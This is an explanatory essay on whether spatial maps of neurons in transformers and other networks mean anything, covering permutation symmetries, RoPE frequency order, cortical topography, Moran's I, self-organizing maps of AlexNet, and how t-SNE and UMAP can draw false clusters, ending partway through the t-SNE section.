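# What spatial layouts of neurons imply when transformers have no topography

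## What the position of a neuron means in a transformer

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a long list of numbers, and revises these lists in a stack of layers. An ordinary transformer gives its neurons no locations, but researchers who study the inside of these networks often draw the parts of a layer as points on a flat map. On many of these maps, points that behave alike form patches, and the result can look much like a diagram of brain regions. The coordinates come from a source outside the ordinary transformer, such as a program that arranged the points after training or an extra rule that the designers imposed during training. Whether a patch corresponds to anything the network does depends largely on how the coordinates were produced.

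Every layer contains two blocks. The attention block moves information from one token to another. The feed-forward block works on each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix to produce a longer vector, applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry, and multiplies by a second matrix to restore the original length. A *neuron*, or unit, is one coordinate of a layer's activation vector, usually one entry of that longer, hidden vector. Saying that a neuron responds to French means only that its value tends to be large when the text is French.

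The *residual stream* links the blocks. It is a vector for each token that every block takes as input and adds its output to. In the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, this vector has 768 numbers and the hidden feed-forward vector has 3,072.

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers study directions in activation space instead. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a separate network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation vector by adding up only a few of them. Each direction is an SAE *feature*, and a feature is active on an input when it is included in the sum.

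Knowing when a neuron or feature is active does not show what it contributes. *Ablation* gives better evidence, by removing or replacing the activity of chosen parts and testing what the model can no longer do. In *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, Bayram (2026) masked 87 attention heads, the parallel components that make up an attention block, that seemed to copy facts from earlier in a text. The model's accuracy at finding a hidden passphrase fell from 1.00 to 0.00. Masking 87 random heads did not lower accuracy. This control is needed because a network will fail at almost any task if enough of it is removed.

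### Reordering a layer

Leaving out a final constant, the feed-forward block computes

y = W₂ f(W₁x + b₁)

Here x is the incoming vector and f is the nonlinear function. Row 5 of W₁ and entry 5 of b₁ determine when neuron 5 is active, and column 5 of W₂ holds what neuron 5 adds to the output. So the output is a sum with one term per neuron, and the order of the terms does not affect it. As *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) states, the ordering of neurons within a hidden layer is therefore arbitrary.

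To write this in matrix form, let P be a permutation matrix, which shuffles the entries of a vector. Replacing W₁ with PW₁ and b₁ with Pb₁ reorders the neurons, and replacing W₂ with W₂P⁻¹ moves each neuron's outgoing column with it. Because f acts on each entry separately, shuffling before f gives the same result as shuffling after it, so the new output is W₂P⁻¹P f(W₁x + b₁). The P⁻¹ and P cancel, leaving the original output, W₂ f(W₁x + b₁).

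Suppose two neurons, A and B, receive the input x = (3, 1), and their activation function f is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Neuron A has incoming weights (1, −1) and bias 0, so its activation is 3 − 1 = 2. Neuron B has incoming weights (2, 0) and bias −1, so its activation is 6 − 1 = 5. With outgoing weights of 4 for A and −1 for B, the output is 4 × 2 − 1 × 5 = 3. If B is stored first instead, the hidden vector becomes (5, 2), the outgoing weights become (−1, 4), and the output is still −5 + 8 = 3. If the outgoing weights had kept their original order, the output would have been 4 × 5 − 2 = 18, so the incoming and outgoing weight matrices have to be reordered together.

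The neurons in a layer of 3,072 can be ordered in 3,072! ways (about 10^9,381), all of which give the same function. Each feed-forward block can be reordered independently of the others (*Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers*, 2025). Training does not favor any order either. Every neuron's initial weights are drawn at random from the same distribution, and the usual update rules treat all neurons alike, so a run that started from a shuffled copy of the initial weights would end in the same network, shuffled in the same way (aside from rounding errors). Neighboring neurons such as 17 and 18 would therefore respond to similar things only by coincidence.

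Reordering neurons does not change the correlation between two neurons' activations or the angle between their incoming weights. Such similarities make maps possible, because a post-hoc layout, meaning one computed after training, looks for positions that match them. Some similarities are safer to use than others. With ReLU, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged. This rescaling would move the neuron on a map built from raw distances between weight vectors, but not on one built from correlations.

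The numbering of sparse autoencoder (SAE) features is as arbitrary as the numbering of neurons, because an SAE is a network with one hidden layer and its features are the units of that layer. The angles between feature directions, however, are not arbitrary.

Many recent language models use a *gated* feed-forward block, which has two incoming matrices instead of one:

y = W_down ( f(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x) )

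The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The permutation argument still works as long as the same P shuffles the rows of both W_gate and W_up, since each neuron has a row in each. The gate also makes it possible to flip the sign of a neuron's row in W_up and its column in W_down without changing the output. This flip reverses the sign of the neuron's activation and of its correlation with every other neuron, so a map that puts positively correlated neurons together would move it to a different neighborhood. Whether two neurons appear to respond alike can therefore depend on a sign convention, unless the map ignores signs.

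### The residual stream

A hidden neuron belongs to one block, but all blocks share the residual-stream coordinates because they read from and write to the same vector. Swapping coordinates 17 and 203 therefore requires swapping them in the token embeddings, in every layer and in the output matrix.

The normalization step, which rescales the residual stream before each block, determines which coordinate changes can preserve the network's function. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, works this out for the two common kinds, LayerNorm and RMSNorm. LayerNorm subtracts the vector's mean and then rescales. Flipping the sign of a single coordinate would change the mean, so the only possible changes are reordering the coordinates and flipping all their signs at once. RMSNorm divides by the root mean square of the entries, which doesn't depend on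 their signs, and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. Because it doesn't subtract the mean, coordinates can be reordered and each sign can be flipped independently. Coordinate 17 in one model can therefore be minus coordinate 203 in another model that computes the same function.

Sweeney also checked the theory numerically. Random relabelings of the permitted kind changed the output scores of seven models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, by at most 0.000128, which is rounding error. Flipping signs independently in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, changed the scores by as much as 105.8.

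The residual stream can also be rotated. A rotation preserves a vector's length and therefore its root mean square, but the gains scale each coordinate separately, so they must first be folded into the neighboring weight matrices. Any rotation then preserves the function, provided that the embeddings, all layers and the output matrix share it, as *ARO* (2026) explains. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) shows that LayerNorm models can be put in the same form. After a rotation, each new coordinate is a blend of many old ones. A map of residual-stream coordinates is therefore harder to justify than a map of hidden neurons, where f acts on each entry separately and rules rotation out.

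A coordinate's number is still useful as a name, although consecutive numbers do not imply any special relation between coordinates. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, found that individual residual-stream units in Llama 3.1 8B correlate strongly from one layer to the next, above 0.8 even early on. This is roughly what one would expect, since each block adds to the stream rather than replacing it. Sweeney found that 96 to 100 percent of coordinates also kept their positions in models fine-tuned from the same base. Between separately trained models, at most a few percent had a stable counterpart.

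### The orderings a transformer does have

A transformer's layers and tokens do come in a fixed order. Layer 5 uses the output of layers 1 to 4, and swapping two layers gives a different network. The order of tokens comes from the text, and in language models that generate text, each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it.

The order of attention heads in a layer means nothing, but the grouping of coordinates into heads matters. Each head computes a *query*, a *key* and a *value* vector for every token. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key determines how much of the second token's value the head passes to the first. The block then adds up the contributions of its heads, so whole heads can be reordered, as *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) shows. The grouping matters because each dot product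 uses only query and key coordinates from the same head. (In models where several query heads share one set of keys, the sharing groups also have to stay together.) Within a basic head, the coordinates are even more arbitrary than in a feed-forward layer, because one can multiply the queries by any invertible matrix and undo it in the keys.

*Rotary position encoding* (RoPE), the standard way open language models represent word order, removes most of that last freedom. RoPE groups the coordinates of each query and key into pairs, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates the point by an angle proportional to the token's position. Pair i rotates by c^(−2i/d) radians per token, where d is the number of rotated coordinates and c is a constant, often 10,000. In the dot product of a query and a key, the two rotations partly cancel, leaving a rotation that depends only on the distance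 between the two tokens.

Each pair rotates at its own speed. In Llama-2-7B, where d is 128 and c is 10,000, pair 0 completes a turn every 6.3 tokens, while pair 63 takes about 54,000, many times the model's context window of 4,096. Exchanging the learned weights of a fast pair and a slow pair would change what the head computes. The pairs therefore have a real one-dimensional order by frequency, which is the same in every head.

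Even this frequency order differs from the index order. In the four models Bayram studied most closely, coordinate j pairs with coordinate j + d/2, so the slowest coordinates are not grouped together at the end of the vector. Other models store the partners side by side. Bayram had to compute the frequency order before ablating anything.

Trained models visibly use the frequency axis. *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding* (Jin, Mei and colleagues, 2025) reports that query and key coordinates more than five times the average size in their head cluster at nearly the same coordinates across heads. The value vectors, which RoPE does not rotate, have no such clusters, and neither do GPT-2 and OPT, which are older models without RoPE. *Rotary Outliers and Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* (Jonasson, 2025) offers an explanation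 for where the clusters fall. Most of the outliers are in pairs that rotate too slowly to complete a full turn within the model's context length, so their contribution never cycles back to its starting value and can keep attention to distant tokens low. By that criterion, only the slowest 18 of Llama-2-7B's 64 pairs are candidates. In Phi-1, a small model with 16 pairs, pair 10 makes slightly more than one turn, and the largest values jump sharply at pair 11.

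This band on the drawing comes from the architecture rather than the drawing method. When Jin and colleagues replaced the massive values in it with an average, Llama3-8B's score on grade-school math problems fell from 76.9 to 4.0 percent, while its accuracy on facts about cities, which it had memorized in training, fell only from 99.4 to 88.2 percent. Disturbing other values did no harm, but that control is weak because overwriting the smallest entries removes much less signal than overwriting the largest.

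Bayram's comparison is fairer. Zeroing the 32 lowest-frequency coordinates out of 128 in the fact-copying heads cut recall from 1.00 to 0.18, while zeroing 32 random coordinates cut it only to 0.98. Zeroing the lowest-frequency coordinates in other heads in the same layers had no effect. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (2026) found that high and medium frequencies matter more than low ones in heads that attend to tokens at a fixed distance back. So position along the frequency axis predicts function, unlike position in a feed-forward layer.

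### Position in the cortex

The patches on neuron maps can be compared with the cortex, the folded outer layer of the mammalian brain. A neuron in the cortex has a location whether or not anyone maps it. Its connections are physical fibers, and longer fibers take up more space and use more energy.

Neighboring neurons in the cortex also tend to respond alike, which is called *topography*. Adjacent spots on the retina project to adjacent spots in the visual cortex, and there are similar maps for the skin and for the range of audible pitches. According to *Cortical Maps* (Swindale and Goodhill, 2022), these basic maps cover half the surface of the human cortex. More abstract properties can vary smoothly too. In the primary visual cortex of cats and monkeys, most neurons respond most strongly to edges at a particular angle, and that angle shifts gradually across the surface. In some places the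 angles circle around a point, in a pattern called a pinwheel.

A common explanation for why neurons that respond alike sit close together in the brain is that this saves wiring if they need to communicate. But saving wiring cannot fully explain the brain's layout. Kaiser and Hilgetag (2006), in *Nonoptimal Component Placement, but Short Processing Paths, due to Long-Distance Projections*, searched for other arrangements of 95 areas of the macaque cortex and found one that would shorten the total wiring by 32 percent.

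Neuroscientists disagree about whether the maps have a function. Wilson and Bednar (2015), in *What, if anything, are topological maps for?*, reviewed four leading theories of how maps form and concluded that none requires the spatial pattern to be useful. One of the theories relies on the self-organizing map, an algorithm that fits a grid of units to data while making the responses of neighboring units more similar. It reproduces the cortical patterns well, but related algorithms that don't link neighbors in this way learn equally realistic responses without forming a map, so the map looks like a by-product. Wiring theories, in their view, assume a map-like organization instead of explaining it.

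Comparisons between animals also suggest that neurons can function without an orderly spatial layout. Rodents have neurons sharply tuned to edge angle, but these are scattered almost at random. In *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience*, Haueis and Margulies (2026) report that 30 percent of the squirrel monkeys examined lack ocular dominance structures, the alternating areas that respond mainly to the left or right eye. They report that others have these structures in only part of the primary visual cortex, and that vision is intact in both groups.

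Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), however, argue in *Interneuron and glial mechanisms underlying V1 orientation map dynamics* that the pinwheel layout has computational advantages. In their account, neurons in the smooth zones are sharply tuned and suit precise edges, while those at pinwheel centers are broadly tuned and suit textures. The researchers also point out that the rodent arrangement is not fully random, because tuning similarity falls with distance over short ranges. Swindale and Goodhill mention a more modest benefit, that maps let simple local growth rules accomplish what would otherwise require detailed genetic instructions.

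These benefits are easier to defend for tissue that has to grow and be wired than for computation itself. *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Cortical Micro-circuits* notes that in its model of the cortex, any spatial arrangement of the columns that preserves their connections would do the same information processing. The same point applies to the neurons in a feed-forward layer. Resemblance to a brain map is therefore poor evidence that the patches on a transformer map have a function, especially since it is disputed whether the patches on brain maps have one.

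### Measuring smoothness with Moran's I

Impressions of patchiness are unreliable, so studies of topography often report *Moran's I*, a statistic that compares each position's value with the values next to it:

I = (N / S) × [ Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ (xᵢ − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄) ] / [ Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)² ]

N is the number of positions, xᵢ is the value at position i (for example, how strongly that unit prefers verbs to nouns), and x̄ is the average value. The weight wᵢⱼ is 1 if positions i and j are neighbors and 0 otherwise, and S is the sum of the weights. The result is near 1 for large smooth regions and near 0 for a random arrangement.

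Consider sixteen units on a 4 by 4 grid, eight with the value +1 and eight with −1, in two arrangements:

```
 +1  +1  −1  −1          +1  −1  +1  −1
 +1  +1  −1  −1          +1  −1  +1  −1
 +1  +1  −1  −1          +1  −1  +1  −1
 +1  +1  −1  −1          +1  −1  +1  −1
```

Because the average is 0 and every squared deviation is 1, I equals the share of neighboring pairs that match minus the share that differ. If only squares that share an edge count as neighbors, the grid has 24 pairs, 12 vertical and 12 horizontal. On the left, all the vertical pairs match, and in each row two horizontal pairs match and one differs. That makes 20 matches and 4 mismatches, so I = 16/24, or 0.67. On the right, the vertical pairs still match but every horizontal pair differs, so I = 0.

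A perfectly regular pattern can have an I of 0, as the alternating columns do, while a checkerboard would have an I of −1. Interpreting a single value also requires a null model, a comparison case without the structure in question. Randomly shuffling these sixteen values gives an average I of about −0.07 with a standard deviation of about 0.19, so 0.67 is well outside the usual range.

The two grids hold the same sixteen values in different positions. In the cortex, researchers measure the positions. *TopoLM* (Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a language model trained to have a spatial layout, cites an I of 0.96 for a human brain map of verb and noun preference. In an ordinary transformer, somebody has to choose the positions. A program that places similar neurons side by side will tend to produce a high I on the data that guided the placement, whatever the neurons do. Shuffling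 the finished map is therefore too easy a test. A fairer test is to run the same program on data without the structure in question and see how high I gets.

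## A self-organizing map built on a trained vision network

Doshi and Konkle (2023), in *Cortical topographic motifs emerge in a self-organized map of object space*, made a map from the responses of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. One zone of the map responds more strongly to animals and another to inanimate objects. A patch that responds to faces lies mostly in the animal zone and a patch that responds to scenes lies mostly in the object zone, much as in the part of the human brain that recognizes objects. The AlexNet layer used to make the map has no spatial arrangement, and its 4,096 neurons can be reordered as freely as the hidden neurons of a transformer. The coordinates came from a self-organizing map (SOM), so it matters how much of the layout a SOM produces by itself.

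### The algorithm

A SOM is a regular grid, usually two-dimensional, of a few dozen to a few hundred units. Each unit has a fixed place on the grid and a *prototype*, a vector of the same length as the data vectors. Fitting changes the prototypes but not the grid positions. Kohonen (2013), in *Essentials of the self-organizing map*, describes the version he introduced in the early 1980s, which repeats four steps:

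1. Take one data vector, x.
2. Find the best-matching unit, or winner, whose prototype is closest to x.
3. Move the winner's prototype part of the way toward x, and move the prototypes of nearby units on the grid toward x by a smaller fraction.
4. Go on to the next data vector, gradually reducing the step size and the radius within which neighbors move.

The update for unit i is

mᵢ(new) = mᵢ + h (x − mᵢ), with h = α exp(−d² / 2σ²)

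Here mᵢ is the unit's prototype and d is the unit's grid distance from the winner. The learning rate α is the fraction of the way that the winner's prototype moves toward the input. The neighborhood function h falls from α at the winner to 0.61α at one radius σ from it and 0.14α at two.

Suppose three units in a row, A, B and C, have the prototypes (8, 2), (0, 10) and (6, 4). Let α be 0.5 and σ be one grid step, and let the input be (10, 0). The distance to the input is 2.8 for A, 14.1 for B and 5.7 for C, so A wins and moves halfway to the input, to (9, 1). B is one step from A on the grid, so h is 0.30 and B moves to (3.0, 7.0). C is two steps away, so h is 0.07 and C moves only to (6.3, 3.7). B resembled the input least but moved farthest, because it sits next to the winner. The distance between the prototypes of A and B has shrunk from 11.3 to 8.4.

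At first the radius is about half the width of the grid, so each input moves units across much of the grid toward it, and a rough overall order forms. Kohonen recommends reducing the radius over about a thousand steps but keeping it above half the spacing between units. At a radius of zero, only the winning unit would move, so training would no longer make neighboring units similar.

The prototypes can start as random vectors, but fitting is much faster if they start as an even grid on the plane of the data's first two principal components. These are the two perpendicular directions in which the data vary most.

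### Why neighbors end up alike

In the simplest version of the algorithm, every unit within the radius moves by the same fraction h. Subtracting the update of one such unit from that of another eliminates x:

mᵢ(new) − mⱼ(new) = (1 − h)(mᵢ − mⱼ)

If h is 0.3, the difference between the two prototypes shrinks by 30 percent for any input. Two neighbors can move apart only when one is inside the radius and the other is outside.

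The finished map has the same bias. Kohonen shows that once the process is stable, each prototype is a weighted average of the inputs won by the units around it. If each average covers a 5 by 5 block of the grid, two adjacent units share 20 of their 25 cells, so their prototypes will be similar. Rougier and Detorakis (2020) point out in *Randomized Self Organizing Map* that similar neighbors are a direct consequence of the grid and the learning rule. They would appear even if the data contained no groups.

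### Folding the data onto a sheet

However, similar data vectors can land far apart on the grid, because the grid has two dimensions and most data vary in more. Verleysen explains in *Feedforward models* that if data fill a three-dimensional space evenly, no arrangement on a flat grid preserves all of their neighborhoods.

The same problem arises when a line has to cover a square. A line of 16 units can cover a 4 by 4 square by running back and forth:

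```
  1   2   3   4
  8   7   6   5
  9  10  11  12
 16  15  14  13
```

Consecutive units always cover adjacent cells, but so do some units that are far apart, such as 1 and 8, which are seven steps apart on the line. The left half of the square, a single region, appears on the line as three separate patches (units 1–2, 7–10 and 15–16).

*A Survey and Implementation of Performance Metrics for Self-Organized Maps* (2020) describes the topographic function, which detects such cases by counting the units whose shares of the data touch even though the units are more than a chosen distance apart on the grid.

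Rougier and Detorakis found breaks and split regions with a variant of the SOM that places its units irregularly and links each to only a few neighbors. When they fitted it to the three-dimensional cube of red, green and blue mixtures, the sheet showed a recognizable spectrum with local ruptures. On images of handwritten digits, 0, 1, 2, 3 and 6 formed large clusters, while each of the other five digits was split into two or three clusters. Breaks form more easily with sparse links, so a standard SOM may have fewer. The prototypes on either side of a border between two digits were very similar. The borders looked sharp because each unit was colored by its most likely digit, so a sharp border on a map doesn't necessarily mark a gap in the data.

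Folding can produce patches even when the data has no clusters. In *A comparison between a neural network model for the formation of brain maps*, Obermayer, Schulten and Blasdel used a SOM to model the primary visual cortex. Each input had five numbers: two for a location in the visual field, two for the preferred edge angle and the sharpness of tuning, and one for the balance between the eyes. They drew the inputs uniformly from a region of this five-dimensional space, so there were no clusters. The fitted sheet still had alternating stripes for the left and right eye, repeated patches for each angle, and pinwheels, and its statistics closely matched recordings from macaques. The researchers describe the pattern of angles as one of "local correlation and global disorder".

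The size of a region is not a reliable sign of its importance either, because more units settle where the data are denser. In one-dimensional maps, the density of units is proportional to the density of the data to the power 2/3, according to *Winner-Relaxing Self-Organizing Maps*, so where the data are eight times as dense, the units are four times as dense. A large animal zone on a map of photographs may partly reflect how many of the photographs show animals.

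### AlexNet's responses on a 20 by 20 grid

Doshi and Konkle used an AlexNet already trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. They ran 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, through the network and recorded the 4,096 activations in the last layer before the output. Each photograph's activations formed one data vector for the SOM.

The SOM had 400 units in a 20 by 20 grid. Its prototypes started on the plane of the first two principal components, which the researchers estimated from 400 images. The researchers then trained the map on all the photographs for 100 passes, starting with a learning rate of 0.3 and a neighborhood radius of 10 grid steps. AlexNet's weights stayed fixed throughout.

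The 400 units are new prototypes, not AlexNet neurons. Each neuron corresponds to one entry in every prototype, so no neuron has a place on the map. Reordering the layer's neurons would reorder the entries of the data vectors and the prototypes in the same way, so all distances and the resulting map would stay the same.

Doshi and Konkle computed a map unit's response to a new picture by running the picture through AlexNet and taking the dot product of the layer's activations with the unit's prototype. This let them test the map with pictures from earlier brain-imaging experiments and compare the results by eye with published brain maps.

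The test for animacy and size used 240 pictures, 60 each of big animals, small animals, big objects and small objects. Size means real-world size, so a chair counts as big and a mug as small even if the pictures are equally large. Each unit's color showed which group gave the higher average response. The preference shifted from animals to objects along one axis of the map and from small to big along the other.

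Some of this layout may have existed before the map was fitted, because its two axes started as the first two principal components. Earlier studies cited in the paper had linked animacy to the leading components of such networks and real-world size to the second. Doshi and Konkle found that using different images to estimate the components made almost no difference, but this doesn't show what would happen from a random start.

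The zones persist even when people cannot identify the objects. The researchers repeated the test with "texforms", scrambled pictures that keep local texture and coarse shape but that people cannot recognize. The animacy map from the texforms correlated at 0.93 with the original animacy map, and the size map at 0.85 with the original size map. The map may therefore separate furry textures and rounded shapes from boxy ones, rather than animals from objects as such.

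To find regions for faces and scenes, Doshi and Konkle used 30 pictures from each of eight categories, with buildings standing in for scenes. They measured each unit's selectivity for a category with d′, the difference between its average response to that category and its average response to all the others, relative to the spread of the responses. Units with high scores for faces and units with high scores for buildings clustered in different parts of the map. The most face-selective unit responded more strongly to every face than to any other picture, and it also responded more strongly to faces in a second set of 400 color pictures.

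They also measured whether the face region lies in the animal zone, as it does in the brain. They ranked the units by face selectivity and, going down the list, plotted the share of animal-preferring units passed so far against the share of object-preferring units. The area under this curve is 1 if all the animal-preferring units come first and about 0.5 if the two properties are unrelated. For faces, the area was 0.88 with the first set of pictures and 0.73 with the second. For scenes and the object zone, it was 0.75 and 0.65.

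The significance tests for these overlaps are too lenient. Doshi and Konkle compared each area with the areas from 1,000 random shuffles of the selectivity scores. Shuffling destroys the smoothness that the SOM imposes, and two unrelated smooth patterns overlap heavily by chance far more often than two shuffled ones. A better comparison would keep both patterns smooth, for example by sliding one across the other.

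### Evidence that the order depends on the data

Other controls in the study are stronger because they run the same algorithm on different data. Doshi and Konkle fitted SOMs to the same layer of an untrained AlexNet and directly to the image pixels, and the large animacy and size zones did not appear in either case. The update rule was the same, so neighboring units on those maps should still have similar prototypes. The zones must therefore depend on what AlexNet learned.

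In *Dual computational systems in the development and evolution of mammalian brains*, Imam, Kielo and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison across the senses. They fitted 25 by 25 SOMs to the activations of networks trained for vision, touch, hearing and smell. They then stimulated one small part of each network's input at a time, such as a 3 by 3 patch of pixels or a single sound frequency, and noted which part activated each map unit most. Their order index is close to 1 if neighboring units prefer nearby parts of the input and close to 0 if the preferences are scattered at random. The index was 0.90 for vision, 0.86 for touch and 0.89 for hearing, but only 0.11 for smell. A model of relational memory, the ability to infer how objects or places relate to one another, also produced a disordered map.

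The vision and smell maps came from the same algorithm with the same neighborhood rule, so the rule doesn't guarantee that a particular property will vary smoothly across the sheet. (For hearing, the researchers adapted the rule to one-dimensional frequency data.) The networks' initial wiring doesn't fully explain the difference between the maps either. The vision, touch and hearing networks began with local connections, but when Imam and colleagues also trained fully connected networks from scratch, these developed local connections for the same three senses and scattered ones for smell. Forcing the smell network to start with local connections left its map disordered and made it worse at its task.

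However, the index measures order only against positions in the input, so the low score for smell doesn't mean that neighboring units had unrelated prototypes. Pixels have real positions, and nearby pixels tend to have similar values, but the simulated smell receptors have positions only in a one-dimensional list, where neighbors do not respond alike. If that list is as arbitrary as the order in which a layer's units are numbered, no useful map could have scored highly. The result is good evidence that order on a SOM depends on structure in the data, but weaker evidence that smell lacks a smooth map of some other kind, such as one based on chemical similarity.

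### Separate modules or one shared space

Doshi and Konkle conclude that face and scene regions need not be separate modules with their own specialized mechanisms. Such regions can come from smoothly mapping a single representational space that distinguishes all kinds of objects. They offer this as a plausible account of the brain's layout, but don't claim that the brain forms its regions this way.

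The map also differs from the brain. The brain has three zones, for big objects, small objects and animals of all sizes, while the map has four because it separates big animals from small ones. The map has a distinct patch for cars, which the brain lacks, and no separate patch for bodies. Doshi and Konkle traced the four-way split to the similarities between AlexNet's responses, without using the SOM, so the SOM did not create it. A SOM can reliably lead to findings like this, which can be checked from the responses alone. Another is that faces occupy a compact part of AlexNet's response space.

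A SOM cannot show whether the network has a face module, because it uses only the distances between response vectors. Rotating the 4,096-dimensional space so that a few coordinates held all the information about faces would not change the distances, the winners or the map. A network with a small group of specialized face neurons and one that spreads the same information across the whole layer can therefore produce identical maps. The case against built-in modules is based instead on AlexNet's design, which has no branch reserved for faces, but training could still have produced specialized neurons.

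Ablation could settle that question. Researchers could silence the neurons that respond most strongly to faces and test whether AlexNet loses more accuracy on faces than on other images, then silence equally active neurons as a control. Deleting the face patch from the SOM would not affect AlexNet, which never uses the map. Other researchers have used SOMs to assign positions to a network's own neurons, so a patch can be ablated. However, some researchers who train networks with a spatial layout argue that positions added after training do not bring the same benefits.

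## Clusters that t-SNE and UMAP draw in nearly unclustered data

The self-organizing map of AlexNet had no places for the network's own neurons, but t-SNE and UMAP can plot neurons directly. Both methods give every data point its own position on an open plane. A data point can be a photograph, a sentence, a neuron described by its weights or activations, or an SAE feature described by its direction. Researchers have plotted language-model features with UMAP and used t-SNE to look for brain-like "lobes" among them. Both methods tend to produce groups of points separated by white space, and *On the continuum limit of t-SNE for data visualization* (2026) notes that t-SNE can draw clusters that the data do not contain.

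### How t-SNE places points

Van der Maaten and Hinton (2008) introduced the method in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*. It begins by turning distances into *affinities*. The affinity of point i for point j is

p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

The sum includes every point except i, so point i's affinities for the others add up to 1. They decrease with distance, following a bell curve, or kernel, of width σᵢ.

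Users set these widths indirectly by choosing a *perplexity*, defined as 2^H, where H is the entropy of a point's affinities in bits. The program searches for the width that gives each point that perplexity. A point that splits its affinity equally among 30 others has a perplexity of 30, so perplexity is a smoothed count of neighbors. Typical values are 5 to 50. The widths are smaller where the data are denser. The program then combines the two directions into one affinity per pair, pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n, where n is the number of points.

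Similarity on the map follows a different curve:

qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σₖₗ (1 + ‖yₖ − yₗ‖²)⁻¹

Here yᵢ is the map position of point i, and the sum runs over all pairs. This curve has a heavier tail than a bell curve, which helps with what van der Maaten and Hinton call the crowding problem. Eleven points can all be the same distance from one another in ten dimensions, but only three can in a plane. A plane also has too little area for all the points that are a moderate distance away, and the heavy tail lets the program move them much farther out. Similarity falls to 1 percent of its maximum when two map points are 9.9 units apart, compared with 2.1 units on the bell curve exp(−d²). Some of the white space between islands therefore comes from the choice of curve.

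The program looks for map positions that minimize the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two sets of numbers:

C = Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

This loss heavily penalizes placing close neighbors far apart, because p is large and q is small. It only lightly penalizes placing distant points side by side, because their p is almost zero. The only penalty is that they use up some of the total similarity, which must add up to 1.

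The slope of the cost with respect to one map position is

∂C/∂yᵢ = 4 Σⱼ (pᵢⱼ − qᵢⱼ)(yᵢ − yⱼ)(1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹

Each step moves the points to reduce the mismatch between their affinities and their similarities on the map. Two points attract each other when their affinity exceeds their similarity on the map and repel each other when it is lower. In the original version, the points start in a tight random cloud, and the program multiplies every affinity by 4 for the first 50 of 1,000 steps. This *early exaggeration* strengthens the attraction, so clumps form early and have room to move past one another. Coda, Arias-Castro and Mishne (2025) warn in *Cluster and then Embed* that this stage can form false clusters in weakly clustered data unless it stops soon enough.

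### How UMAP differs

McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, start from a graph that links each point to its k nearest neighbors. The link from i to j has the weight

w(i→j) = exp(−(d(i,j) − ρᵢ) / σᵢ)

where d is the ordinary distance and ρᵢ is the distance from i to its nearest neighbor. The program chooses σᵢ so that the weights add up to log₂ k, which is 4 if k is 16. If the two directions have weights a and b, the combined link has the weight a + b − ab.

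Because of the subtraction, the link to the nearest neighbor has a weight of 1, however far away that neighbor is. Neighbors at distances of 10, 10.1 and 10.3 get the same weights as neighbors at 1, 1.1 and 1.3, provided that the remaining distances also shift by 9.

UMAP lays out the graph by minimizing a cross-entropy between the link weights and the similarities of points on the map. The similarity of two points at distance d is 1 / (1 + a·d^(2b)), where a and b are here constants that depend on *min-dist*, a setting that controls how tightly points may pack together. With both constants at 1, this is the t-SNE curve before normalization. Linked points attract each other, and to save time UMAP computes repulsion only from a random sample of other points. It usually starts from a layout computed from the graph instead of random positions.

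In their 2025 review, *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues write that the main difference between t-SNE and UMAP is that UMAP pulls linked points together more strongly, which makes its clusters more compact. The details of how each method weights its links matter little.

### Adding a constant to every squared distance

*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) provides the main evidence about false clusters. Its central observation is that adding the same constant to every squared distance does not change the t-SNE affinities.

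Suppose a point has only two others to choose from, at squared distances of 1 and 4, and let 2σ² be 3. The bell curve gives e^(−1/3) = 0.717 and e^(−4/3) = 0.264, so the affinities are 0.73 and 0.27. If the squared distances are 101 and 104 instead, both terms shrink by the same factor, e^(−100/3). The factor cancels in the division, and the affinities are again 0.73 and 0.27. In general,

exp(−(D + C)/2σ²) = exp(−C/2σ²) × exp(−D/2σ²)

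where D is a squared distance and C is the constant. The perplexity is 1.79 in both cases, so the search for a width would settle on the same σ.

However, the farther point used to be twice as far away as the nearer one (distances of 2 and 1), and now it is only 1.5 percent farther (10.20 and 10.05).

Any dataset can be changed in this way if there are enough dimensions. One method is to give each point a new coordinate of its own, with the value √(C/2) for that point and zero for all others. Any two points then differ by √(C/2) along two new axes, which adds C to their squared distance.

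Multiplying all distances by the same number does not affect the t-SNE map either, because the widths scale with them. Adding a constant and then shrinking all distances can therefore bring any data set arbitrarily close to a *regular simplex*, in which all points are equally far apart, without changing the maps t-SNE can produce.

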